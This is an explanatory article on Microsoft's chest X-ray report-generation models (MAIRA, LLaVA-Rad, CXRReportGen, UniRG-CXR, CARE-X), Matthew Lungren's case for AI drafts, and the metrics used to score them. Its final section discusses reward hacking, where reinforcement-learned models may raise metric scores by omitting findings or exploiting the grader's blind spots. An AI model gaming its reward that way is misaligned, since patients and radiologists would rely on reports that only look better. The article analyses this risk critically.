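# Matthew Lungren on automated radiology report generation at Microsoft

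## Lungren's case for reports drafted by AI

Automated radiology report generation uses a machine-learning model to write a radiology report from a medical image. Much of the work concerns the chest X-ray, the most common radiology procedure in the world according to Microsoft's *Unlocking next-generation AI capabilities with healthcare AI models* (2024). Matthew Lungren, an interventional radiologist (a doctor who uses live imaging to guide procedures inside the body), promoted the idea while he was a scientific executive at Microsoft and co-wrote some of the papers behind it. He argues for having the model draft the report and a radiologist check, correct and sign it. This formally leaves the radiologist in charge, but how far it does so in practice depends on the quality of the drafts and on how people read them.

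### What a radiologist writes

A chest X-ray is a flat picture in which the heart, lungs, ribs and any tubes or wires overlap. The radiologist usually gets a line or two about why another doctor ordered it, and often an older film for comparison. Most of the skill is in deciding what a shadow is. A hazy patch at the bottom of the left lung might be fluid, infection, a collapsed bit of lung or an effect of how the patient was lying.

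The radiologist then describes what the image shows in the findings section, including normal structures. It might say that the heart is of normal size, there is a little fluid at the left lung base, and the feeding tube ends in the stomach. The impression follows and summarises what the ordering doctor needs to know, which may be only that the fluid is new since Tuesday. Most American radiologists dictate both sections into speech-recognition software. The report becomes final at sign-off, when the radiologist approves it and takes professional responsibility for it.

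When a model drafts the report, the text exists before the radiologist has said anything, and possibly before the radiologist has looked at the image. The radiologist then checks a report instead of composing one. Omissions are harder to catch than false sentences, because the draft gives no cue that a finding is missing, and the radiologist can discover it only by looking at the image afresh.

### From detection to drafting

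Lungren joined the Stanford faculty in 2014, ran a pediatric interventional radiology service there and co-founded the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI), according to Stanford University's profile *Matthew Lungren*. In the April 2025 podcast *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment*, he told Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, that his AI research began by chance. He wandered into a seminar by the computer scientist Andrew Ng on software that sorted photographs of cats and dogs, and thought medicine could use the technology. He and Ng started with chest X-rays because, by his count, two or three billion are taken each year. The result was CheXNet (2017), a neural network for detecting pneumonia that its makers described as "radiologist-level". He recalled that colleagues at that year's big radiology conference wanted to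 know whether he was coming after their specialty.

CheXNet detected findings but did not write reports, and detection alone is a mixed benefit to a busy department. Curtis Langlotz, who directs AIMI, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to follow up every detection and decide whether it is real. A draft report, by contrast, takes over a task that radiologists already have.

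By the time Lungren was making that case, he had moved into industry. ACR's *Innovating Healthcare with AI* (2024), a podcast page from the American College of Radiology, mentions a period at Amazon Web Services. Stanford AIMI's *Matthew Lungren, MD* lists him as chief medical information officer at Nuance, the medical dictation company that Microsoft bought. At Microsoft, he became chief scientific officer for Health and Life Sciences, a title that most articles still use but that is out of date. Eon (2026), a company that tracks incidental findings in radiology reports, announced in August 2026 that he was joining its board and said he had moved from that post to AI technical advisor in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer. Stanford's profile lists both jobs in the past tense. He remains an adjunct professor at Stanford and practises interventional radiology part-time at the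 University of California, San Francisco.

He told Lee that keeping up clinical work had been "non-negotiable" when he went into industry, and that he still walks past a fax machine at the office. So he knows the tedium he wants to remove. When he made these arguments, he was also an executive at the company that sells the dictation software the drafts would go into.

### If a conversation, why not an image?

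Lungren's case began with a study of radiology report text, which he and Javier Alvarez-Valle of Microsoft carried out with seventeen co-authors. They described it in a Microsoft Research blog post, *GPT-4’s potential in shaping the future of radiology*, in November 2023. The team tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, on tasks such as classifying diseases and summarising findings as an impression. They tried several prompting methods and compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and specialised radiology models. On some tasks it beat the previous best by about ten percentage points. Its impressions were comparable to those of experienced radiologists, and reviewers sometimes preferred them. Lungren and Alvarez-Valle still wanted human oversight, more validation and clinical trials.

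The result is impressive, but it covers the easier half of the problem. GPT-4 wrote impressions from findings that a radiologist had already put into words after looking at the image, so the model never had to interpret the image itself.

A year later, Lungren extended the idea to images in an interview with Mary Henderson for the *RSNA 2024 Daily Bulletin*, the newspaper of the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting. The piece ran under the heading "Industry Focus" and ends by inviting readers to Microsoft's booth. Lungren started from DAX Copilot, a working product from Nuance that listens to a consultation and writes a clinical note for the doctor to edit. He told Lee that Nuance had wanted to build this for about a decade. But patients also talk about things like a cousin's wedding or a sick dog, and for years a person had to go through the transcript and pick out what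 belonged in the note. GPT-4 could do that. Lungren asked Henderson why software that can turn a transcript into an editable note couldn't do the same with an image. The radiologist would look at the image and the note, then "edit and sign it, just as if it came from a resident".

The two cases are less alike than Lungren's question implies. A doctor who corrects a DAX note was in the room and remembers what the patient said. A radiologist has no such memory to rely on and can check a draft report only by reading the X-ray, which is the job itself. A proper check can therefore save the radiologist from dictating the report, but it saves very little of the time spent examining the image.

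The measured savings are consistent with this. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on a study of 23,960 radiographs in which drafts from a generative model cut documentation time by an average of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5 percent, which puts the time without a draft at a little over three minutes. One of the researchers, Dr. Abboud, says he has seen gains of 40 to 50 percent, but that is an impression he gave in an interview, and the measured average is much lower. He says he reaches his own conclusions about the patient before reading the draft. Saving half a minute per film is worthwhile over a day of films, though the time saved is in typing.

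### Whose time, and where

Lungren gives two kinds of reason for having AI draft reports. The first is the state of radiology in the United States. He told Lee that departments can't keep up with the volume of images, training isn't producing enough radiologists, and working radiologists are burning out. His remark that AI is "going to save time before it saves lives" supports this argument, though he was talking about paperwork in general, not X-rays. His blog post *Expanding Healthcare AI Models to New Modalities and Capabilities* (2025) adds a figure from Alan McMillan, a professor of radiology at the University of Wisconsin. McMillan's group tuned a Microsoft image model to identify normal chest X-rays. They estimated that, at a setting that caught 99 percent of abnormal X-rays, the model could cut radiologists' work on normal ones by 42 percent. This would save time reading images as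 well as writing reports, but the model would classify one in a hundred abnormal X-rays as normal.

His other reason comes from his interest in global health. Some countries, he said, have five imaging experts for the whole population, and for them draft reports "can't come fast enough". The need is real, but the resident analogy doesn't fit it well, because it assumes someone is available to edit and sign each draft, and five people can't review a nation's X-rays however good the drafts are. Such a country would benefit most from reports that are safe to act on before any radiologist has seen them, which demands much more of a model. Lungren seems aware of this, since in the same answer he forecast some reporting without a radiologist by 2028.

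### Small parts instead of one big model

In that April 2025 conversation, Lungren acknowledged that AI models for medical images lagged behind language models. Language models had reached o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, while medical image models were "probably in GPT-2 land". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could write fluent paragraphs but do little else. Lungren called this difference the multimodal medical AI gap.

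His answer is to build the system from separate components. He told Henderson that Microsoft had chosen open-source components over a "giant 'god' model", which would be too bulky to run in more than one place. A fairly light image model converts the X-ray into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the report. Microsoft itself adds that a single model for every kind of medical data needs huge integrated datasets and a great deal of computing power, and that many healthcare organisations have neither. With separate components, a hospital can tune the image model on its own X-rays, keep control of its data and use whichever general-purpose language model it likes. When Henderson wrote, the University of Wisconsin–Madison was tuning the image model with a database of 2.5 million chest X-rays.

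This looks like sensible engineering, and it also suits a company that rents out the components and the computers they run on. But because of the gap Lungren describes, the language model has only the information about the image that the image model passes along. A better language model will produce a better-organised report and may flag two findings that don't fit together, but it can't recover a nodule that the image model missed. Lungren's post includes Microsoft's warning that nobody has established how well the catalogue's models perform in diagnosis, and that they are not meant for clinical use as they stand.

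The product that followed reflects this. In *Seamless human + AI collaboration*, a year after the first interview, Henderson described a radiology version of Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX Copilot. The product works alongside Microsoft's dictation software and can take in draft text from "research-grade" image models that the hospital or another company has built. Microsoft was selling the software that receives the draft and letting the customer choose the model that writes it.

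### Is it like a resident's draft?

A resident is a doctor in specialist training. In a teaching hospital, the resident often reads the film first and writes a preliminary report. A senior radiologist, called the attending, then reviews the film and the report before signing. This works partly because the attending knows the resident's habits, such as calling pneumonia too readily or forgetting to check the ribs at four in the morning. If a sentence looks odd, the attending can ask about it, and the resident will point to the film to explain. The resident will also probably do better the next week after being corrected.

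People can also get used to a model's habits, up to a point. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive calls at first and 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped questioning it, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Some rejected half of the positive calls while others accepted nearly all of them, so it seems unlikely that everyone had learned the same thing about the software. The tool also answers only one yes-or-no question, whereas a draft report makes a dozen statements about different parts of the chest, each with its own error rate, and a software update can change all of those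 rates overnight.

Questioning the model is harder still. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, says that when software marks something without giving reasons, the radiologist is left wondering whether it is a mistake or something too subtle for a human to see. Richard Bruce, the Wisconsin radiologist who worked with Microsoft on the draft-report project, told Henderson that he hopes for models that radiologists can talk to and ask for more information. That would help, but a language model's answer to "why did you write this?" is also generated text, and it may not match whatever produced the original sentence.

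Lungren told Lee that doctors learn most in the first two or three years after training, when "you can turn around, and there's no one there". A resident is on the way to that position and knows it, but a model never gets there, and the attending's corrections don't change the model unless somebody retrains it on them.

Woojin Kim, a radiologist and an executive at the imaging-AI company HOPPR, says in Imalogix's *Rethink Imaging* that some attendings delete technically correct AI drafts and dictate the report again because they like the way their own reports sound. Presumably they do the same with residents' drafts.

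A model's draft would deserve the comparison only if its mistakes were regular enough for a supervisor to learn and stayed that way from one version to the next. Radiologists would also have to keep reading the image for themselves, as Abboud does, even after months of drafts that were fine. It isn't safe to assume that they will, or that a radiologist and a model together will do better than either alone. Lungren conceded to Lee that research on doctors working with GPT-4 was not bearing out that old promise "really that well yet".

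A resident can point to a finding on the image, and the supervisor would need some substitute for that when checking a model's draft. Henderson writes that when Dragon Copilot summarises a patient's earlier reports, it attaches links that let the radiologist check each fact against its source. A sentence about an X-ray has no source document to link to, so the model would instead need to mark the location of each reported finding on the image.

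## How the models write a report and point to the image

To mark where a finding is, a model must track which part of the image its information came from. The models in the papers Lungren co-wrote can do this because they first cut the X-ray into small squares. They use the separate components Lungren favours: an image encoder, a language model that writes the findings section, and an adapter that connects the two.

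### One X-ray in 1,369 squares

*MAIRA-1* (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023), which Lungren co-authored, introduced the first model in Microsoft's MAIRA line. One example in the paper is an X-ray of a man with a breathing tube. The software shrinks the image until its shorter side is 518 pixels long, trims it to a square and divides it into 1,369 patches (37 rows of 37), each 14 pixels across. An encoder already trained on 838,000 chest X-rays then produces a list of numbers for each patch.

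A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers too. The adapter, a small network, converts each patch's list into the kind the language model uses for tokens. The language model can then treat the X-ray as 1,369 extra tokens in its prompt, alongside the doctor's reason for ordering the exam and an instruction to describe the findings. It writes the report one token at a time, basing each on the image, the instruction and the text so far. Hyland and colleagues trained the adapter and the language model on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, until the model's predictions came close to what the radiologists there had written.

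For the man with the breathing tube, MAIRA-1 wrote a fluent report that was mostly right. It put the end of the tube 5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, but the radiologist had written 6 cm. It placed an opening in his feeding tube too high. It also called the lungs clear, though the radiologist had noted a slightly collapsed area behind the heart. The model could not measure the breathing tube's distance because nothing in its input gives the scale of the image, so it can only produce a distance typical of such reports.

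The choice of encoder made a large difference. When Hyland and colleagues replaced a general-purpose encoder with the one trained on chest X-rays, the reports improved on every measure they used. Even so, the finished model mentioned only 14 percent of the masses and nodules in the radiologists' original reports on the same images, compared with 84 percent of the tubes, wires and other devices.

### A model small enough for a hospital to run

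LLaVA-Rad has the same three parts and was developed out of concern for privacy and cost. In *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, a preprint that Lungren also co-authored, Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that hospitals have reason to worry about sending patients' images to a company's servers, and that the largest models are hard to run anywhere else. LLaVA-Rad has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes. The model can write reports on a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, so a hospital could keep it on its own premises. In the preprint's tests, it beat Google's 84-billion-parameter Med-PaLM M on most measures, though the larger model did better on the five most common findings.

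The team trained the model in three stages on eight A100s, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The first stage took eight hours and taught the encoder to match X-rays with their own reports, using 697,435 image-report pairs from seven datasets. In the second, which took four hours, they trained only the adapter. They gave the model the image without the reason for the exam, so that it had to rely on the picture. The last stage took 16 hours. They put the reason for the exam back in and trained the adapter together with a small set of extra weights in the language model, which takes much less computation than adjusting all seven billion weights.

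| Dataset | Source of the X-rays | Pairs | Text that goes with the image |
|---|---|---:|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Hospital in Boston | 353,350 | Radiologists' reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 190,999 | Sentences built from labels |
| PadChest | Hospital in Alicante, Spain | 89,540 | Radiologists' reports, in translation |
| BraX | Hospital in São Paulo, Brazil | 19,309 | Sentences built from labels |
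| CANDID-PTX | Hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand | 19,237 | Sentences built from labels |
| VinDr | Two hospitals in Vietnam | 15,000 | Sentences built from labels |
| JF Healthcare | About 300 township hospitals in China | 10,000 | Sentences built from labels |

GPT-4 did much of the preparation. It translated the Spanish reports, sorted the Boston ones into sections and fixed broken words. Five of the datasets had no reports, only labels for whether a condition was present. According to the preprint's main text, GPT-4 wrote reports from those labels, but the methods section describes stock sentences, such as "There is evidence of" followed by the name of the condition. More than a third of the 697,435 "reports" are of this kind.

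The abstract's claim that LLaVA-Rad trains in one day on all those pairs is also slightly overstated. The three stages take 28 hours in total, and only the encoder was trained on the full collection. The parts that produce text were trained only on the Boston reports, which the team considered better. The other six datasets helped only a little. With an encoder trained only on Boston images, the model scored 55.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference reports on 14 kinds of finding, compared with 57.3 for the full version, and its wording was just as close to the radiologists'.

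The privacy argument is convincing for a hospital that wants to run the model. Retraining it is harder because the training method depends on GPT-4 to clean up the reports. To retrain it on its own records, a hospital would need a private arrangement with a cloud provider or a capable language model on its own machines. It would also need staff to maintain the model and notice when it starts going wrong.

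### Comparisons with an X-ray the model never had

Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so their reports often describe changes. If a training example pairs one image with the sentence "the effusion has increased", the model can't infer the increase from the image. It learns only that reports tend to contain such phrases, and it writes them about as often as radiologists do. In another of Hyland and colleagues' examples, the radiologist described fluid in the lungs that had got worse since the previous exam, but MAIRA-1, which had no earlier image, called the fluid new.

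Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tried to solve this by having GPT-4 remove comparisons from the training reports. That is hard to specify, and even the worked example they gave GPT-4 still describes a bruise on the lung as "grossly stable", which is a comparison. They also kept the original versions of many reports in the training data.

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Lungren also co-authored, gives the model the earlier study instead. Besides the current frontal X-ray, the model can take a side view, the previous frontal image and the report on it. It can also take three short sections of the current report, which give the reason for the exam, how the images were taken and which earlier exams the radiologist consulted. Everything except the current frontal image is optional, so the model trains on cases with and without an earlier study and can learn to make comparisons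 only when it has one.

To test this, Bannur and colleagues trained one version without any earlier studies. It still made comparisons with earlier studies at close to the usual rate for the Boston reports, about 75 percent. The version trained with earlier studies made far fewer comparisons when the team withheld those studies. Results for the side view were similar. A model that had never received a side view mentioned one in roughly 36 percent of reports, while the full model did so in 5.1 percent when it was given none.

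This reduces one kind of invention, but it doesn't show that MAIRA-2 can judge change by comparing two images. Bannur and colleagues suspect that it relies on cues in the text instead. If the comparison section reads "None", for instance, the model can use that word alone, without any image, to avoid inventing a comparison.

MAIRA-2 also did less well on X-rays from the Mayo Clinic when Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared it with its successor, MAIRA-X, in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. MAIRA-X scored higher by ten percentage points or more on several measures. It had the advantage of training on 3.1 million Mayo studies, but a hospital that installs MAIRA-2 will also be using a model that was not trained on that hospital's X-rays. Lungren did not co-write the paper.

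### Writing a box

MAIRA-2's other addition is the grounded report, in which each sentence about a finding with a definite location comes with one or more boxes on the image. The language model writes the boxes as it writes words. Bannur and colleagues laid a grid of 100 columns and 100 rows over the image and added 200 tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each column and one for each row. After a sentence such as "There is a left-sided pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), the model writes four of these tokens, two for the column and row of the box's top left corner and two for those of the bottom right. An earlier system had a separate token for every point on its grid, which would require 10,000 tokens here and would not show the model which points are close together.

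Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had tried to connect words with places in the image without training the model to do it. When LLaVA-Rad writes a word, it gives more weight to some of the earlier tokens than to others, and those tokens include the patches of the X-ray. Plotting the weights over the image produces an attention map. But the language model has 32 layers with 32 sets of weights in each, so every word has 1,024 maps, and they highlight different regions. Averaging the maps from the 20th layer usually gave the most sensible picture, though in some cases it didn't line up with the finding. Someone who can choose among a thousand maps after looking at the X-ray will probably find one that highlights the right spot. A radiologist can mark a box right or wrong because it gives one definite location.

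To learn to write boxes, a model needs reports that already have them. In *PadChest-GR*, de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) built a public dataset of such reports from 4,555 studies at the Alicante hospital. They had funding from Microsoft, but Lungren was not involved. GPT-4 split the reports into sentences that each described one finding and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists then discarded studies with poor images or faulty sentences. Two of them independently reviewed each of the 7,037 remaining abnormal findings and drew boxes around those with a clear location. About 12 percent got no box, mostly because they were spread through the lungs or, like thinning bones, had no specific location.

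The two radiologists often disagreed about where a box should go. The typical overlap between their boxes was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two boxes of the same size have that overlap when one is shifted sideways by about 30 percent of its width. Some radiologists drew several small boxes around patches of disease where others drew one big one. Long tubes are also hard to mark with a box, because a rectangle that contains a whole feeding tube covers a lot of the chest, and the doctor mainly wants to know where the tip is.

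Only 3,183 of MAIRA-2's 72,226 grounded training examples came from PadChest-GR. The rest came from a private collection of American X-rays, so outsiders can test the model on the public data but can't rebuild it.

### The version for customers

Microsoft offers developers a research model, CXRReportGen, that also draws boxes around findings on the image. According to Microsoft's model card, *CxrReportGen*, the model follows the MAIRA-2 framework but combines the BiomedCLIP encoder with Phi-3-Mini, one of Microsoft's small language models.

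Hospitals can use a private preview to tune the model to their own reports. In *Fine-Tuning Healthcare AI Models*, Microsoft employee jamesonmerkow (2025) tried this with PadChest, using text without boxes. The tuned model's score for matching the radiologists' two-word phrases rose from 1.8 to 13.1 out of 100. Its score for identifying findings rose from 43.4 to 53.1, but only from 38.5 to 40.0 for the five most common findings. So a good part of the improvement was in matching the wording of the Alicante hospital's reports. In one example, the original model wrote several sentences about an X-ray, while the tuned one wrote just "Radiological signs of COPD", a chronic lung disease. This matched the radiologist's report exactly, but it gives a reader less to check.

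The University of Wisconsin project shows how a radiologist might use the boxes. Microsoft explains in *RSNA 2024*, a post about that year's radiology meeting, that the radiologist can click on part of the draft to see the place on the image it refers to. Microsoft doesn't name the underlying model or give any results.

### What a box helps a radiologist check

Clicking on a sentence to see where the finding is on the image should save time. The benefit is probably small when the sentence already gives the location, since a radiologist can find a large effusion at the base of the left lung without a box. Bannur and colleagues cite interviews in which radiologists and other clinicians said that words alone were less helpful for small or overlapping findings, such as a mass behind the heart. Boxes could also help doctors who aren't radiologists.

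Microsoft Research's *PadChest-GR*, the post that announced the dataset, says grounding "can mitigate the risk of AI fabrications". jamesonmerkow goes too far in writing that boxes provide "direct verification of the model's reasoning". MAIRA-2 writes the sentence first, so the finding is already in the report when it draws the box. Part of its training was to repeat a given phrase and add boxes, and in those examples the finding was always there. *CURE* (2026) describes a related problem: given the name of a body part, MAIRA-2 often just repeats the name and adds coordinates. A box is useful for showing the radiologist where to look, but the model can draw an equally neat one for a finding that doesn't exist.

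This seems to happen often. In the second version of their paper, Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 on X-rays from the private American collection. They counted a box as correct if at least half of it fell inside the radiologist's boxes. When a sentence was right and had a box, the box was correct 69 percent of the time. But only 33.5 percent of all sentences with boxes had both the right text and the right place. So the reference report apparently didn't support about half of the sentences with boxes, compared with about a quarter of all sentences, presumably because easy statements such as "no pneumothorax" don't get a box.

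That comparison is strict, since a sentence can fail because of one wrong detail. A chest radiologist who reviewed 20 of the reports from the same collection accepted 123 of their 135 sentences without changes and compared the drafts to the work of a "junior-to-mid level resident". This is close to Lungren's own analogy, but it is one person's opinion of 20 reports.

Bannur and colleagues hypothesized that checking would be easier but did not measure it. Research on other ways of explaining AI advice to doctors gives only modest support. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

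Boxes don't help with omissions, which accounted for 15 of the 25 corrections that the chest radiologist made to MAIRA-2's drafts. Statements that something is normal don't have boxes either. If a grounded model made the same mistake as MAIRA-1 did with the man on the breathing tube, it would write that his lungs were clear and draw no box. A radiologist could agree with every box in the draft and still miss the collapsed area behind his heart.

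## How invented and missed findings are counted

The most reliable way to count invented and missed findings is to have radiologists check drafts against the images. That is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have software compare each draft with the reference report, which a radiologist originally wrote for the same X-ray. The software counts findings that appear only in the draft as hallucinations and those that appear only in the reference report as omissions. The totals depend on how the software compares the reports and on how complete the reference report is.

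### Scores that miss a missing "no"

Suppose a radiologist wrote "There is no evidence of pneumothorax on the right side" and the draft reads "There is evidence of pneumothorax on the right side". Without the word "no", the draft reports air around the right lung when there is none. BLEU-2, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many of the draft's words and two-word phrases also occur in the reference. Here, all nine words and seven of the eight phrases do. After a small deduction for being too short, the draft scores about 0.84 out of 1. If the model had written "No right pneumothorax", which is correct, it would have scored 0, because neither of its two-word phrases occurs in the radiologist's sentence.

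Other scores compare medical content. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes several used for a public leaderboard of report-writing models. One uses CheXbert, a program that labels each report for 14 conditions, and measures how closely the two sets of labels match. It would catch the missing "no", but not a pneumothorax on the wrong side, since the labels don't include location. RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, so it can tell left from right. The leaderboard's main score, RadCliQ, combines both with two measures of how similar the wording is.

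Lungren is the last-named author of the 2020 paper on CheXbert and a co-author of the 2021 paper on RadGraph. He also co-wrote the paper describing MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection that researchers use for many of these comparisons.

### Having GPT-4 count the errors

In the LLaVA-Rad preprint, which Lungren co-authored, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues introduced CheXprompt, a metric that leaves the comparison to GPT-4. Given a draft and its reference report, GPT-4 counts six kinds of error:

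- a finding that is only in the draft
- a finding that is only in the reference report
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier study that the reference report doesn't make
- a missing comparison, where the reference report describes a change since an earlier study

GPT-4 also decides whether each error is clinically significant. Overlooking a large pneumothorax would be, while calling a tiny effusion "small" probably wouldn't.

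The team tested the metric on 200 pairs of reports, each with a radiologist's report from MIMIC-CXR and an AI-generated one. Six radiologists had marked the same kinds of error in them. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which takes two AI-generated reports at a time and checks whether the metric and the radiologists agree on which is worse. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. CheXprompt scored above 0.75 for total errors and above 0.70 for clinically significant ones. None of the older metrics tested, which included RadGraph and RadCliQ, scored above 0.57. Leaving ties aside, 0.75 means agreement on about seven comparisons in eight, and 0.57 on slightly fewer than four in five.

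The team then compared GPT-4 with individual radiologists. They set one radiologist aside at a time, averaged the error counts of the other five, and measured how far that radiologist and GPT-4 each were from the average. The difference was 0.71 errors per report for the radiologist and 0.55 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was at least as close to the consensus as a typical radiologist. The older GPT-3.5 did much worse because it counted too many errors, so the metric's accuracy depends on the model used.

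But two graders can agree on the number of errors without agreeing on which ones. If a radiologist flags a missed effusion and GPT-4 flags the position of a tube, each has counted one error, which is perfect agreement on both tests. This may not matter much for ranking models, but it matters more for finding the errors in a particular draft or training a model to avoid them.

Measured by CheXprompt, very few of LLaVA-Rad's drafts were usable without changes in 2024. On MIMIC-CXR, 6.79 percent had no clinically significant errors and 2.58 percent had no errors at all. The other models compared did worse, including GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Some of the errors were unavoidable because LLaVA-Rad never received an earlier X-ray. On two other collections, up to 26 percent of its drafts were error-free, so the choice of X-rays also makes a big difference.

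### Checking sentences in both directions

RadFact comes from the MAIRA-2 paper, which Lungren also co-authored. It has no list of error types. Instead, a language model decides whether each sentence in one report has support in the other. Bannur and colleagues define logical precision as the share of draft sentences that the reference report supports, which falls when a model invents findings. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the draft supports, which falls when the draft leaves findings out. Here is an invented example:

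| Draft sentence | Supported by the reference? | Reference sentence | Supported by the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged. | Yes | The heart is enlarged. | Yes |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | Yes | There is a small left pleural effusion. | Yes |
| There is no pneumothorax. | Yes | There is no pneumothorax. | Yes |
| There is consolidation at the right lung base. | No | A feeding tube ends in the stomach. | No |
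| | | There is an old right rib fracture. | No |

The reference report supports three of the four draft sentences, so logical precision is 75 percent. The draft covers three of the five reference sentences, so logical recall is 60 percent. RadFact needs both numbers because a model could get perfect precision by writing only one safe sentence.

For a grounded report, RadFact also checks the boxes. Suppose the draft above has boxes for the heart, the effusion and the consolidation, and only the effusion's box is in the right place. Grounding precision covers only the sentences with correct text, so it is one out of two, or 50 percent. Spatial precision covers every sentence with a box, so it is one out of three, or 33 percent. On the private American X-rays, MAIRA-2's grounding precision was 69 percent and its spatial precision was 33.5 percent. Each measure also has a recall version, which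 starts from the radiologist's boxes.

On MIMIC-CXR, the reference reports supported only 52.9 percent of MAIRA-2's sentences. The others did not necessarily contain invented findings, because RadFact counts a whole sentence as unsupported if any part is wrong, such as whether a correctly reported pneumothorax has grown. It also gives trivial and dangerous mistakes the same weight, and it can't detect contradictions within a draft because it checks each sentence separately. On the American X-rays, the RadFact logical scores were above 70 percent, but the chest radiologist accepted 91 percent of the sentences in a small sample, so RadFact may be stricter than a radiologist editing a draft.

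### When the draft is right and the report isn't

CheXprompt and RadFact both compare a draft with a reference report, and neither uses the image. Suppose the patient in the example does have consolidation at the right lung base, but the first radiologist missed it or didn't think it worth mentioning. The draft is right, but CheXprompt counts a false finding and RadFact lowers the precision. If the radiologist instead reported something that isn't there, a draft that correctly leaves it out is marked as having an omission. CheXprompt's validation can't rule out either problem, because the six radiologists also marked drafts against reference reports.

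The effect could be large for findings that radiologists don't routinely look for. Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X* (2026) describes a study of 43 cases in which CT had confirmed a mildly widened aorta. The original X-ray reports identified 5 of them and missed the rest, usually because the doctor had ordered the X-ray for another reason. A system that measured the aorta on the X-ray found 40. If a model had put those 40 findings into draft reports, a comparison with the originals would have counted 35 of them as inventions. The study included only people with the condition, so it doesn't show how often the system would report a widened aorta in someone whose aorta is normal.

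### Abnormal X-rays are much harder

The best broad comparison of models comes from the ReXrank Challenge, a competition that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) published the results as *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026. They tested 24 models on a private set of 10,000 studies from 67 American sites and separated the normal X-rays from the abnormal ones.

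MAIRA-2's drafts were free of significant errors on 92 percent of normal X-rays but only 42 percent of abnormal ones. The best result on abnormal X-rays was 43.3 percent, from MedVersa, a medical imaging model that several of the organisers had helped to build. The abstract describes this as "less than 45% error-free reporting", but those drafts could still contain lesser errors. Under a stricter standard that Zhang and colleagues also applied, which ruled out any "actionable" error, the three leading models' drafts passed on only 11 to 13 percent of abnormal X-rays.

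A model can do well on normal X-rays by writing much the same normal report every time, so an average over all X-rays can make it look good even if it is not much help with sick patients. MedVersa's rank also varied by site, from first at several to as low as 20th at others.

### Training a model on the metric

Microsoft has since published two research models that learn from metrics like these, UniRG-CXR in January 2026 and CARE-X in August. Lungren did not co-author either one, although both use RadGraph, and UniRG-CXR also uses CheXbert and CheXprompt.

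LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-2 learned by predicting the next word in radiologists' reports. Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-X* that this has the same flaw as counting matching words, because training penalizes the model no more for getting "no" wrong than for a harmless change of wording. They and the UniRG team therefore added reinforcement learning. The model writes several drafts for the same X-ray, software scores each against the reference report, and training makes drafts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

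Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained UniRG-CXR in two steps. They first rewarded similar wording and agreement on CheXbert and RadGraph, then added a reward of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of CheXprompt errors. A draft with no errors earns 1, and a draft with three earns a quarter. According to Microsoft Research's *UniRG*, errors fell steadily during training when CheXprompt was part of the reward and showed no consistent improvement when it wasn't. In the finished model, 21.3 percent of drafts had at most one error, compared with 16.1 percent for MedVersa and 3.1 percent for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. Another 14.8 percent had four or more, compared with 32.3 percent for MedVersa.

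The model now learns from something closer to what a radiologist cares about, but it risks learning whatever raises the score. If GPT-4 tends to overlook a certain kind of error, training won't discourage the model from making it. The model also learns to omit findings that radiologists leave out of the reference reports, because it loses reward for correctly reporting, say, a widened aorta that the radiologist didn't mention.

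It also becomes harder to tell whether a better score means a better report. CheXprompt itself measured the fall in UniRG-CXR's errors. Before that, the model had trained on three of RadCliQ's components, in proportions taken from RadCliQ, and it then took first place on a leaderboard that uses RadCliQ as its main score. As a precaution, Liu and colleagues limited how far the second step could move the model away from the first. They also report that the model improved on RaTEScore, a metric that was not in the reward.

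Ranjit and colleagues call this danger "reward hacking" and introduced CARE-X's rewards in stages to reduce it. They also tested the model with CRIMSON, a metric they had not used in training. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, which can inflate a score, and penalises errors according to how urgent they are. CARE-X scored highest on all four test collections. A perfect score is 1, and on MIMIC-CXR CARE-X scored 0.236 and MedVersa 0.170. The team calls this strong evidence that the improvement is not specific to the rewards. But they never ran CRIMSON on the version of CARE-X from before reinforcement learning, so the result shows that CARE-X compares well with other models but not how much of that came from the rewards.

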